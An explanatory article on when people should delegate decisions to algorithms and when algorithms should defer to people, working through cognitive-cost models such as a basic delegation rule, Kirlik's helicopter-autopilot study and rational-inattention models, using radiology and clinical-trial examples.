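# When people should delegate decisions to algorithms, and when algorithms should defer to people: models of cognitive cost

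## What it costs to decide, to hand over and to check

Economics, psychology and computer science all study how to divide decisions between people and algorithms. A person delegates when they hand a decision or task to an algorithm, whether or not they check the result. An algorithm defers when it hands a decision to a person. Researchers have compared what people and machines each do well since Fitts's work in 1951, as Lubars and Tan recount in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019).

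Who should decide depends on cognitive cost as well as accuracy. Cognitive cost is the time, attention and mental effort it takes to think a case through, or to operate a tool, check its output or answer its questions. Someone slightly more accurate than an algorithm may still be better off delegating if deciding is tiring enough and the decision matters little enough. It may also make sense to ignore a more accurate algorithm that takes too long to use. Formal models of cognitive cost make these conditions exact.

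Breast cancer screening is a good place to see the options. European programmes have radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) twice, although around 97% turn out normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for this work. With an algorithm that can also read the image, there are five ways to arrange things:

1. The radiologist decides alone.
2. The radiologist takes advice. Older software marks a region to look at, and newer software also rates how suspicious the region is. The radiologist still reads the image and makes the decision.
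3. The radiologist, or the programme, delegates. The algorithm reports the image and nobody looks at it.
4. The radiologist delegates and checks. The algorithm produces a reading, and the radiologist looks for errors in it before signing.
5. The radiologist receives only the cases that the algorithm defers. A deferral rule, meaning the rule by which a system decides which cases go to a person, sorts the images beforehand.

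In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The software defers every other examination to at least one radiologist, as Constantin reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (2026). The certificate covers only organised screening, not patients with symptoms, and Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the software at once. The researchers Rajpurkar and Topol have argued for dividing cases in roughly this way. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they think that merging the radiologist's and the algorithm's readings into one process encourages people either to neglect the algorithm or to accept it uncritically.

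Taking an algorithm's advice and delegating to it with a check are hard to tell apart in practice. A radiologist who takes advice starts from the image, while one who delegates with a check starts from the algorithm's answer. A radiologist who glances at the answer and agrees has effectively delegated, even if this is called taking advice.

### Four kinds of cost

Psychologists have good evidence that thinking has a cost, though this cost is the easiest to doubt because radiologists are paid to think. Kool and colleagues found that people choose the less demanding of two tasks even when both take the same time and have the same chance of error. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* cites this result alongside many similar ones. *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* reports an experiment in which people had to choose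 between hard thinking and physical pain, and they accepted some pain to avoid the thinking.

A formula that includes effort needs a unit for it. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* proposes measuring effort by forgone reward. If someone turns down three dollars to avoid a harder version of a task, avoiding the extra difficulty is worth at least three dollars to them. Experimenters in the tradition of *Wagers for work* likewise count a task as more effortful when people demand more pay to complete it. With effort on the same scale as the value of a correct decision, a model can trade one against the other.

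Operating the tool includes entering the data, wording the request, waiting, reading the output and recording the answer. Software can reduce this work as well as add to it. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the co-founder of a company that sells reporting software says that manual reporting took up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. In the same article, Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that a draft written by AI saves a doctor a good deal of time and mental effort.

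Langlotz is more critical of detection software, which he says can slow radiologists down because they have to check every detection to find the false ones. This effort to find errors in an algorithm's output is called verification. People can easily overlook it when a tool is advertised by its accuracy alone.

Interruption matters most when an algorithm defers, since its question may arrive while the person is busy with something else. Drew, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, telephoned 18 radiologists about three minutes into a difficult CT case and asked them to look at another patient's scan. The radiologists spent 11.1 minutes on the first case with a call, excluding time spent on the other patient, and 8.8 minutes on a comparable case without one. The second call did not slow them, and neither call significantly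 affected accuracy. In a separate experiment, filling in a paper form halfway through a case did not slow radiologists either. The delay therefore varies, probably with how closely the interrupting task resembles the one it interrupts and whether the person has had practice. Williams and Drew's *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* (2017), an earlier experiment with a simplified search task, suggests that interruptions slow people because they forget which parts of the image they have already searched.

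### Trust and reliance

These costs help explain why a person's opinion of an algorithm is a poor guide to how much they use it. Trust is a person's belief about an algorithm and willingness to depend on it, while reliance is what they do with its output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from Lee and See (2004), who defined trust in automation as an attitude. Researchers measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing behaviour, for example by recording how far people move from their first estimate towards the algorithm's. Someone who guesses 100, hears the algorithm's estimate of 140 and settles on 120 has moved halfway.

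Mixing up the two has made the evidence harder to interpret. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments on whether explanations affect "trust". In one, explanations raised trust, measured by how often people went along with the machine. In the other, explanations left trust unchanged, measured by answers to a survey. The results look contradictory but may not be, since the experiments measured different things.

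Trust and reliance can also differ in the same people. In a 2003 experiment that Scharowski and colleagues cite, participants trusted some decision aids more than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's hallucinations and shallow reasoning but still relied on it heavily, because social barriers, which are also a cost, kept them from turning to the human experts they trusted more. In a survey about 100 tasks, Lubars and Tan found that trust was more closely associated with people's wish to delegate than difficulty, risk or motivation was, and that respondents overall did not prefer full automation for any task. But the survey dates from 2019 and recorded stated preferences, which are also attitudes.

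Many researchers now study "appropriate" reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as adopting an algorithm's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is a sound ideal, but as a standard for judging people it ignores the effort of telling correct advice from incorrect. If checking takes a lot of effort and errors do little harm, the best policy lets some errors through, and someone who follows it will look over-reliant each time. In a model that includes cognitive costs, over-delegation means handing over more than would be best by a stated objective, so it cannot be identified without one.

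### The basic rule

Let V be the value of a correct decision, that is, how much better it is to be right than wrong. The person is right with probability p_h and pays a cost c_h to decide. The algorithm is right with probability p_a, and delegating to it costs the person c_a, including any checking. Deciding alone is then worth V·p_h − c_h, up to a constant, and delegating is worth V·p_a − c_a. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. Delegate when

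V(p_a − p_h) + c_h − c_a > 0.

The term containing V is the value of the change in accuracy, and the rest is the effort saved. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) reach the same expression for delegation without checking. They give success a benefit b and failure a loss ℓ, so V is b + ℓ, because a mistake forfeits the benefit and brings on the loss.

Suppose the person is right 90% of the time and the algorithm 85%. Deciding takes the person 1 unit of effort and delegating takes 0.2. If a correct decision is worth 10 units, the net gain from delegating is 10 × (−0.05) + 0.8 = +0.3, so the person should delegate, even though the algorithm is less accurate. If a correct decision is worth 20 units, the net gain is 20 × (−0.05) + 0.8 = −0.2, so the person should decide. The two options break even when a correct decision is worth 16 units, which is the effort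 saved (0.8) divided by the accuracy lost (0.05).

High stakes can also favour the algorithm. If the accuracies are swapped, so that the algorithm is right 90% of the time and the person 85%, and the algorithm is laborious to use (c_a = 1.4), delegating is worthwhile only when V is above 8. For smaller decisions, the extra accuracy does not justify the effort of using the algorithm.

Checking changes both the accuracy and the cost of delegating, so p_a must now stand for the accuracy of the result after the check. With the original numbers, if checking raises accuracy from 85% to 89% and the cost of delegating to 0.7, delegating with a check scores +0.2 at V = 10, slightly worse than delegating without one. At V = 20 it scores +0.1, which beats both delegating without a check and deciding alone. At V = 40 it scores −0.1, so the person should decide alone.

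Huang and colleagues use real data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. They counted a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician was correct 44.7% of the time and took 172.5 seconds a case. The AI alone was correct 36.8% of the time. With the AI's output, the clinician was correct 39.5% of the time and took 116.8 seconds. By the basic rule, using the AI saved 55.7 seconds and lost 5.2 percentage points, which is a good trade only if a fully correct reading is worth less than about 1,070 seconds, or 18 minutes, of the clinician's time. A reading that affects someone's treatment seems worth more than that. In Huang and colleagues' fuller model, this clinician also works alone. But 5.2 points here is a difference of two cases out of 38, so the example is more useful for showing how to apply the rule than as a finding about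 radiology.

### Deferring is the same comparison

An algorithm deciding whether to defer can use the same calculation with the signs reversed. It should defer when V(p_h − p_a) + c_a − c_h is positive. With the numbers above, it should hand the case to the person at V = 20, for a gain of 0.2, and keep it at V = 10. If asking also interrupts the person, c_h should include the cost of the interruption. An interruption cost of 0.3 turns the gain at V = 20 into a loss of 0.1, so the algorithm should decide the case itself.

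A person deciding whether to delegate and an algorithm deciding whether to defer have different information. The algorithm can compute its confidence in each case before anyone looks at it, but usually can't tell how busy or tired the person is. People know their own workload, but may not know that the algorithm tends to get a particular image wrong. Knowing the algorithm's confidence in each case allows a finer division of work. At V = 20, handing an image to a radiologist who is right 90% of the time is worthwhile only if the algorithm's chance of being right is below 86%. The algorithm therefore keeps an image it has a 99% chance of getting right and passes one with an 80% chance to the radiologist.

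### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the person's accuracy and effort as fixed, and Huang and colleagues observe that most work on deferral does the same. But people choose how hard to think, and that affects their accuracy. A radiologist, for example, can spend ten seconds or ten minutes on an image. Models of rational inattention include this choice. They assume that people decide how much to learn by weighing better decisions against the cost of attention.

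People also don't know the accuracies exactly, and an average doesn't show how much they vary from case to case. At V = 20, someone who believes the algorithm is right 92% of the time, when it is right only 85% of the time, will expect to gain 1.2 by delegating but will lose 0.2. To do better, people need metaknowledge, the ability to tell which cases they will get right.

The value of a correct decision, V, can also differ between an employee and their employer. Suppose it is 10 for the employee and 20 for the employer. When the employee delegates, the employee gains 0.3 and the employer loses 0.2, or 0.6 if it counts the employee's effort at only half its weight. Neither has made a mistake or shown a bias, and telling the employee to be more careful will not change these amounts.

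The rule also covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out the effect of practice on skill. If a year of delegating lets the person's accuracy slip from 90% to 82%, the sum at V = 20 goes from −0.2 to +1.4. The sum now clearly favors delegating, but only because the person lost skill by delegating when the sum was still negative.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from given costs and accuracies, such as the break-even point of 16, but it cannot provide the costs and accuracies themselves. Experiments can, because the researcher varies one factor and holds the rest constant, but they are less realistic. Of the 22 experimental papers on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Studies of systems in use involve experts and real stakes, but causes are harder to isolate, because busy days differ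 from quiet ones in more than one way and people who rely on a tool differ from people who avoid it.

Observational studies and experiments on interruptions can give different results. Drew and colleagues cite an observational study that found more disputed readings on shifts with more phone calls, but their own experiment found no significant loss of accuracy. The busy shifts may also have had harder cases, or the experiment may have been too small. Drew and colleagues acknowledge that with at most two interruptions per radiologist, they could not have detected a small effect.

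Evidence about one arrangement may also be of little use for judging another. In Vara's large study, published in 2025, radiologists double reading with AI support detected more cancers than those doing ordinary double reading, MedTech Dive reports. But those radiologists were taking advice from the AI, while the certificate is for cases that no radiologist reads.

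## Models in which operating the aid is itself work

The basic rule puts all the effort of using an algorithm into one number, c_a. That is enough for a single decision, but people switch many aids, such as an autopilot or a car's cruise control, on and off as needed. Switching one on takes as long for ten seconds of use as for ten minutes, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how long the person will be busy with something else. A computer multiplies millions of times faster than a person, but it is no help with 28 × 34 if someone has to write the program first. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991), a NASA-funded report, gives this example and develops a model of the general problem.

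### An autopilot that nobody used as intended

Alex Kirlik, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to explain an odd result from a helicopter simulation. One person flew a scout helicopter over 100 square miles of partly forested country for 30 minutes, earning points by collecting cargo and engaging enemy craft. The pilot also commanded four friendly helicopters by typing instructions. Nobody could fly by hand and type at once, so when the pilot turned to the keyboard, the scout coasted to a stop in mid-air, where it was safe but earned no points.

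The researchers provided an autopilot for these moments. The pilot marked a destination on a map with a cursor and pressed a button, and the autopilot flew there, steering around trees. It flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and burned more fuel. The researchers therefore expected pilots to fly by hand, engage the autopilot before typing and take back the controls afterwards.

None of the five people who flew alone did this. Two left the autopilot on almost all the time and one hardly used it. The other two switched back and forth, but were no more likely to have it on when they were typing than when they weren't.

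In hindsight, timing seems to be a large part of the reason. Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds and most typing tasks lasted 5 to 15 seconds, so the setup could take anywhere from a third as long as the typing to twice as long. Some messages were also emergencies, and any delay in sending them raised the chance of losing a friendly helicopter for the rest of the mission.

### Kirlik's model

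Kirlik described the task as a Markov decision process, a model of someone making repeated choices in a system that moves between a fixed set of states. The current state and the chosen action together determine how long the system stays in that state on average, what the person earns per second during that time, and which state comes next. The choice can depend on the current state but not on anything earlier.

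The simulation has four states, because the scout is under either manual or automatic control and a typing task is either waiting or not. The control mode must be part of the state, since engaging the autopilot takes time only when it is off. In every state the pilot can select either manual control or the autopilot. Selecting the mode already in use continues it.

The autopilot earns 1 unit per second, whether or not the pilot is typing. A pilot flying by hand earns M units per second, and nothing while typing. Nobody earns anything while engaging the autopilot, and if a message is waiting, each second of delay costs P units. Kirlik held three of the model's six parameters fixed and varied the others:

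| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Time to engage the autopilot (T) | 0.5 to 10 seconds; about 8 in the simulation |
| Time to disengage it | 1 second |
| Manual performance relative to the autopilot (M) | from 50% up; about 200% is the most a pilot could reach |
| Length of a typing task | 10 seconds |
| Time between typing tasks | 40 seconds |
| Cost of delaying a typing task (P) | 0, 2 or 5 units per second |

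A policy names one action for each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies. Kirlik looked for the one with the highest average earnings over an unlimited session, using a method that Ronald Howard published in 1960. It starts from any policy and solves the equations

g = r_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j

where g is the policy's average earnings per second, r_i is what state i earns per second, a_ij is the rate of moving from state i to state j, and v_j is the advantage of starting in state j. (The term a_ii is minus the total rate of leaving state i, and one of the v's is set to zero.) The next step is to pick, in each state, whichever action makes the right-hand side largest. Repeating both steps until no action changes gives the best policy.

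With so few states, the averages are also easy to work out by hand. Take a pilot who flies 40% better than the autopilot, so that M is 1.4. In a typical cycle this pilot flies by hand for 40 seconds and earns 56 units, then types for 10 seconds and earns nothing. That is 56 units in 50 seconds, or 1.12 per second. Leaving the autopilot on all the time earns 1. A pilot who switches as the designers intended also earns 10 units while typing, but spends T seconds engaging the autopilot and one second disengaging it. For any M, switching therefore earns

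(40M + 10 − P·T) / (51 + T)

units per second. For the pilot at 140%, it earns the following:

| Time to engage | P = 0 | P = 2 | P = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| 4 seconds | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 8 seconds | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

At eight seconds, roughly the real figure, switching is only as good as flying by hand throughout if delay carries no penalty, and worse if it does.

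### Which policy is best

Kirlik found four policies that were best somewhere in the range:

1. Always use the autopilot. This is best whenever the autopilot flies at least as well as the pilot.
2. Always fly by hand. This suits a pilot who is much better than the autopilot when engaging it is slow or delay is costly.
3. Fly by hand until the first typing task, then leave the autopilot on. In the long run this earns the same as always using the autopilot.
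4. Switch to the autopilot for typing and back again afterwards. This is best when the pilot flies better than the autopilot and can engage it quickly at little cost.

Switching beats always flying by hand when

T < (10 − 0.8M) / (P + 0.8M).

The numerator is the gain from using the autopilot while typing, minus the loss from the second it takes to disengage it. The denominator is the loss for each second spent engaging it, counting both the delay to the message and the flying missed. For the pilot at 140%, the limit is 7.9 seconds when there is no penalty for delay, 2.8 seconds when P is 2 and 1.5 seconds when P is 5. At the highest delay penalty, Kirlik found that switching was never best unless the autopilot took a second or less to engage. Otherwise it is best to stay in one mode throughout. Since typing takes up a fifth of the time, flying by hand throughout is better than using the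 autopilot throughout only for a pilot at least 25% better than the autopilot.

A designer could use these limits before building anything. A faster way to engage this autopilot would have made the intended use worthwhile, whereas an autopilot that flew better would mainly have led more people to leave it on. Kirlik (1993), in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, recommends using the method to specify what an aid must be like to help someone with several things to do.

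### What five crews can establish

Five pilots are enough to cast serious doubt on the designers' prediction. If half of all such pilots would use the autopilot as intended, the chance that none of the five would do so is only about 3%. If a third would, the chance is 13%, so it remains possible that a sizeable minority would use it as intended.

The evidence on why they behaved this way is much weaker. Kirlik built the model after seeing the result, and each of the two simple habits is best for some level of manual skill. To test the explanation, someone would have to measure each pilot's skill first and then predict who flies by hand. Kirlik says only that many of the crews may have been acting appropriately. He relies on informal observation for the two who switched back and forth. They seemed to fly by hand when they needed to get close to cargo or to base, because the map cursor was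 too coarse to mark the exact spot.

Kirlik also could not measure P precisely. His explanation relies on a high penalty for delay, yet he reports that most messages were low-priority and only a minority were emergencies. The conclusion holds even without a high P. If engaging the autopilot takes eight seconds and delay carries no penalty, switching is the best policy only for pilots whose performance is between about 123% and 139% of the autopilot's, and even they gain less than 2%.

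A more serious gap is that the model treats all typing tasks alike, though a person may be able to tell a long routine message from a short urgent one. The pilot at 140% forgoes about 10 units by spending eight seconds engaging the autopilot and one second disengaging it. That is not worthwhile for a five-second message but is for a routine message of 15 seconds, so using the autopilot only for long routine messages would have beaten all four policies. None of the crews did this. Perhaps they missed an opportunity, or perhaps sorting the messages was itself too much to think about while flying.

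### When the person is too busy to engage the aid

Kirlik's pilots needed help most when a message was waiting, which was also when engaging the autopilot was most burdensome. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, quotes William Rouse's more general argument that someone with the capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Inagaki also cites an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur in which people doing several tasks at once became less likely to engage the automation as they grew tired, even when they were supposed to use it.

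One remedy is to have the aid start itself. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear reactor in which the automation either waited for the operator's approval, acted unless the operator vetoed it within a set time, or acted and informed the operator afterwards. The procedure finished soonest when the operator had a veto, and the operator's mental workload was lowest when the automation acted first. Waiting for approval gives the operator the most control but was best on neither measure. Automatic starting was not better in every experiment Inagaki reviews, however. In one, people managed one of their tasks better when they could choose when to engage the automation. Automatic starting seems to help most when workload can jump without warning.

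### Misses and false alarms

Kirlik's autopilot was slow but never wrong. When the job is to notice and respond to failures, such as an engine fire, a person and an automatic system may differ mainly in the kinds of mistakes they make. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the two by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

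There are four outcomes. If there is a failure, the person or system either responds to it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If there is no failure, the outcome is either a false alarm or a correct decision to do nothing. Let q be the probability of a failure at each check, m the probability of missing one that occurs, and f the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. With B for the benefits of the two correct outcomes and C for the costs of the two errors, the expected value is

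q[(1 − m)·B_hit − m·C_miss] + (1 − q)[(1 − f)·B_quiet − f·C_false].

As with V in the basic rule, the full price of a miss is L_miss = B_hit + C_miss, and that of a false alarm is L_false = B_quiet + C_false. Subtracting the person's expected value from the system's shows that the automatic system should respond when

q·L_miss·(m_h − m_a) + (1 − q)·L_false·(f_h − f_a) > 0,

where h marks the person and a the automatic system.

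Suppose the person misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of uneventful checks, while the system misses 1% and raises a false alarm in 5%. A miss causes a loss of 1,000 units and a false alarm a loss of 10. If one check in 100 involves a failure, using the system reduces the loss from misses by 0.90 units per check and adds 0.40 from false alarms, so the system should respond. It is right in only 95% of checks, against 99% for the person, but most of its mistakes are false alarms, which do less harm than misses. If one check in 1,000 involves a failure, the system reduces the loss from misses by only 0.09 and still adds 0.40 from false alarms, so the person should respond. The two are equal at about one failure in 226 checks.

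Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion includes errors and their consequences but not effort. Adding the effort saved, c_h − c_a, to the left-hand side can reverse the result, especially when failures are rare, because a person on watch has to attend to every check even though nearly all are uneventful. In the example with one failure in 1,000, the person does better than the system by 0.31 units per check. If watching takes 0.4 units more effort per check than using the system, the system becomes the better choice.

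Time pressure alone can determine whether the person or the algorithm should decide. Inagaki notes that if an engine fails during take-off, the pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide whether to stop and begin stopping. A correct decision that comes too late counts as a miss, so m_h may be high even for an excellent pilot.

### Rational and irrational non-use

Both models show that a person can have good reason not to use a technically sound aid, but not every refusal is sensible. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines "disuse" as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would help, and describes experiments in which effort cannot justify disuse. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 pictures, seeing a computer's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether their own answers or the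 computer's would earn them money on ten of the pictures. Choosing the computer took no work, yet 81% of those who had learned that it was far more accurate than they were still chose their own answers. This looks more like what later researchers call algorithm aversion than like the behaviour of Kirlik's pilots.

Telling the two apart requires knowing how much work it takes to use the aid and how well the person would do without it. These models, like the basic rule, take both as given. In Kirlik's model, pilots fly equally well however tired they are, and they never check the autopilot's course, because it makes no errors. In Sheridan and Parasuraman's analysis, the person's miss rate, m_h, is also fixed. But if people look harder when a failure is likely or would be disastrous, m_h depends partly on q and L_miss, which multiply it in the formula.

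## A model of costly thinking with free machine input

In models of rational inattention, people can make more accurate decisions by giving them more attention, which takes effort. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses such a model to study what happens when a machine gives a person accurate information that takes no effort to read. In the model, the person's decisions never become less accurate overall, but the person may work harder and make more mistakes of one kind.

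### Entropy and the price of attention

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Christopher Sims developed this idea into the theory of rational inattention, which *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews. The theory assumes that all information is available but takes effort to use, and that people can choose exactly what to learn. A manager setting prices, for instance, can follow demand closely when it is low and only roughly when it is high. In older models, people usually chose from a fixed list of tests or reports.

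To put a price on learning, the theory needs a measure of uncertainty. Sims used entropy, which comes from information theory. If someone believes that a statement is true with probability μ, the entropy of that belief is

H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ).

Entropy is zero when the person is certain and reaches its maximum, 0.693, when both possibilities are equally likely. At μ = 0.1 or 0.9 it is 0.325. Nobody knows in advance what they will find out, so the theory charges for the average fall in entropy over everything they might find. The information cost, λ, is the price of each unit:

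cost of thinking = λ × (entropy before − average entropy after).

Suppose λ is 0.5, a correct answer is worth 1, and someone who starts at 50:50 thinks until they are about 88% sure of one answer. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.365, so the thinking costs 0.5 × 0.328 = 0.164. It is worthwhile because it raises the chance of being right by 0.381. Continuing to certainty would add only 0.119 to that chance and cost another 0.183, so the person should stop at 88%.

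If a correct answer is worth V instead of 1, behaviour depends only on the ratio λ/V, so doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving λ. Time pressure and multitasking raise λ, so experimenters can raise it by setting deadlines.

### When thinking is worthwhile

In Boyacı and colleagues' model, the state of the world is either good or bad, and a person has to say which. The person has a prior belief μ that it is good. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

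Suppose the person thinks for a while and ends up believing that the state is good with probability g. They then give the likelier answer, which is right with probability g or 1 − g, whichever is larger. Apart from a constant, λH(μ), the value of ending with this belief is

max(g, 1 − g) + λH(g).

The second term is the effort saved by leaving some uncertainty unresolved. The person's final beliefs must average to the prior, μ, because someone who expected to become more confident on average should already be more confident. The person therefore chooses final beliefs that average to μ and maximize the average value of this expression.

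For g above one half, the slope of the expression is 1 + λ ln((1 − g)/g). This is zero when g/(1 − g) = e^(1/λ), so the expression peaks at

μ_high = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1) = 1/(e^(−1/λ) + 1).

By symmetry, there is an equally high peak at μ_low = 1/(e^(1/λ) + 1). If the prior lies between the two peaks, the best plan is to think until belief reaches either one. Outside that range, any spread of final beliefs has a lower average value than the prior, so the person does best to answer immediately.

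When λ is 0.5, the peaks are at 0.119 and 0.881. A person whose prior lies between them is right 88.1% of the time, whether the prior is 0.2 or 0.5. Within this range, starting out better informed saves effort but doesn't improve accuracy. The range shrinks as thinking becomes harder, from 0.007 to 0.993 when λ is 0.2 to between 0.269 and 0.731 when λ is 1.

### Adding the machine

The state is good only if two facts are both positive. The machine reports the first fact without error and without any effort from the person, who must think to learn about the second. A negative reading proves that the state is bad. A positive reading raises the probability that the state is good from μ to μ⁺, which is μ divided by the chance of a positive reading.

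Take a doctor deciding whether patients are eligible for a clinical trial. A patient qualifies if their blood results meet the criteria, which software can check, and if nothing in their medical notes rules them out, which the doctor has to judge. Suppose 10% of patients qualify, another 15% meet the blood criteria but are ruled out by their notes, and λ is 0.5.

Without the software, the prior of 0.10 is below 0.119, so the doctor rejects everyone without reading the notes and is right 90% of the time. There are no false positives, but all the eligible patients, 10% of the total, are false negatives.

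With the software, 75% of patients get a negative reading, and the doctor correctly rejects them. For the other 25%, the probability of being eligible is now 0.10/0.25 = 0.40, which is worth thinking about. The doctor reads these patients' notes and is right about 88.1% of them. The averages over all patients are:

- Accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.881 = 0.970, up from 0.90.
- Effort is 0.25 × 0.5 × (0.673 − 0.365) = 0.038, up from zero.
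- The doctor accepts 36.9% of the patients with positive readings, and 11.9% of those accepted are ineligible. False positives are therefore 0.25 × 0.369 × 0.119 = 1.1% of all patients, up from zero.
- False negatives are 1.9%, down from 10%.

Accuracy minus effort, the net value, rises from 0.90 to 0.932.

All of the improvement in accuracy comes from the extra thinking. If the doctor only looked at the software's reading, they would still reject everyone, because a patient with a positive reading is still more likely to be ineligible than eligible. Accuracy would stay at 90%. The software helps by showing the doctor which notes are worth reading.

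The effect depends heavily on how expensive thinking is. With the same patients and other values of λ, the model gives:

| λ | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with machine | Effort alone | Effort with machine | False positives alone | False positives with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 97.0% | 0 | 0.038 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 0 | 0.023 | 0 | 1.9% |
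| 3 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software saves effort for a doctor with plenty of time but creates work for a busier one. For a doctor with λ above 2.47, even a probability of 0.40 isn't worth investigating, so the software changes nothing, even though its information is accurate and free. Accuracy improves most, by 7.5 percentage points, when λ is about 0.46, the level at which a doctor working alone is barely willing to think.

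### When errors and effort rise

Boyacı and colleagues prove four general results for this model.

1. Accuracy and net value never fall. Plotted against the prior, accuracy slopes down as far as μ_low, stays flat to μ_high and then slopes up, so the curve never bends downwards. The machine replaces one belief with two that average to it. On a curve of this shape, the average height of two such points is at least the height between them. The curve for net value has the same property.
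2. False negatives never rise. They fall whenever the person would otherwise have made some and a positive reading lifts belief above μ_low.
3. False positives rise when μ⁺ is above μ_low but no higher than μ_high. If μ⁺ is above μ_high but below 1, they rise only when the prior is below 1/(e^(2/λ) + e^(1/λ) − (e^(2/λ) − 1)/μ⁺).
4. Effort rises only if μ⁺ lies between μ_low and μ_high, so that a positive reading leaves the person unsure enough to think. It always rises if the prior was too low to be worth thinking about. If the person would have thought anyway, it rises when (μ/μ⁺) × (H(μ⁺) − H(μ_high)) is greater than H(μ) − H(μ_high).

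In the clinical trial example, the fourth condition holds for every λ between about 0.35 and 2.47. This is why *Human and Machine* associates extra effort with people who are short of time or doing several things at once. A manager who buys such a tool to reduce the workload of busy staff may increase it instead. The staff would still be better off by their own measure, since net value never falls, but they may not have time for the extra effort.

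Boyacı and colleagues also examine the third result in a version of the model where one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. They find that the more it matters to recognise a bad state, and so the more harm a false positive does, the wider the range of conditions in which the machine increases false positives.

### Mistrust and an imprecise machine

People may not fully believe an accurate machine. Boyacı and colleagues represent this with a trust parameter t between 0 and 1. A person's belief moves only a fraction t of the way from the prior to the belief the machine's reading justifies. The machine's input still never lowers accuracy or net value, however low t is.

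A doctor with t = 0.5 would put the chance of eligibility at 0.25 after a positive reading and 0.05 after a negative one, and would find it worth thinking further only after a positive reading. The doctor would expect to be right 93.3% of the time but would actually be right 95.6%, which is less than the 97.0% with full trust but much better than working alone. The doctor would ignore the software completely only if t fell below about 0.06.

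Boyacı and colleagues also find that a mistrusted machine can increase false negatives when the prior strongly favours the good state. But they calculate the errors from the person's own, distrustful beliefs. If the machine is actually accurate, a negative reading means the state is bad, so a person who then answers "bad" is correct, and the increase in false negatives exists only in the person's estimate.

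It becomes real if the machine makes mistakes, a case the same formulas cover. Let m be the probability that the machine gives a negative reading when the state is good, and f the probability that it gives a positive one when the state is bad. By Bayes' rule, the person's belief in the good state should be

(1 − m)μ / ((1 − m)μ + f(1 − μ)) after a positive reading, and

mμ / (mμ + (1 − f)(1 − μ)) after a negative one.

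When used to predict eligibility, the software in the example already has an f of one sixth, because 15 of every 90 ineligible patients have suitable blood results. If it also gave a negative reading for 10% of eligible patients, the doctor's accuracy would be 96.1% and false negatives would be 2.9%. That is still far better than the doctor would do alone, provided the doctor knows how often the software is wrong.

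### When reading the output takes effort

Reading a page of probabilities takes more effort than reading a yes or no, which takes almost none. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models this effort as λ times the information the output carries about the state, measured as the average fall in entropy. The person can read all of the output and act on the result, or ignore it and act on their prior. They read it only if the improvement in the decision is greater than the effort of reading.

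By this rule, the doctor in the clinical trial example should ignore the software, however little attention it takes, because its reading alone never changes the answer. In Boyacı and colleagues' model, the doctor gains from the same reading because it is free and the doctor can follow it up. Gans leaves out the follow-up, so his model suits a score that people act on immediately better than a flag that prompts them to check the notes.

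Counting the effort of reading also means that a less informative tool can be the better one. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and a detailed tool leaves its reader 90% sure of the state while a coarse tool leaves its reader 80% sure. Compared with the coarse tool, the detailed tool raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.1, but reading it takes an extra 0.175 units of information, so it is better only if λ is below 0.57. Between 0.57 and 1.09, either tool would be worth reading, but people would gain more from the coarse one. Between 1.09 and 1.56, they would ignore the detailed tool but still use the coarse one, and above 1.56 they would ignore both.

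Gans uses this comparison to ask whether developers should train an algorithm to account for how much worse some errors are than others. Under his assumptions, this makes the output less informative but easier to use. He points out that the argument depends on people being unable to simplify the output themselves. A designer can often simplify it for them by keeping the more informative algorithm and showing broad risk bands or a recommendation. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) applies rational inattention to the similar design question of how many recommendations to show someone who is searching, since a long list can overload them.

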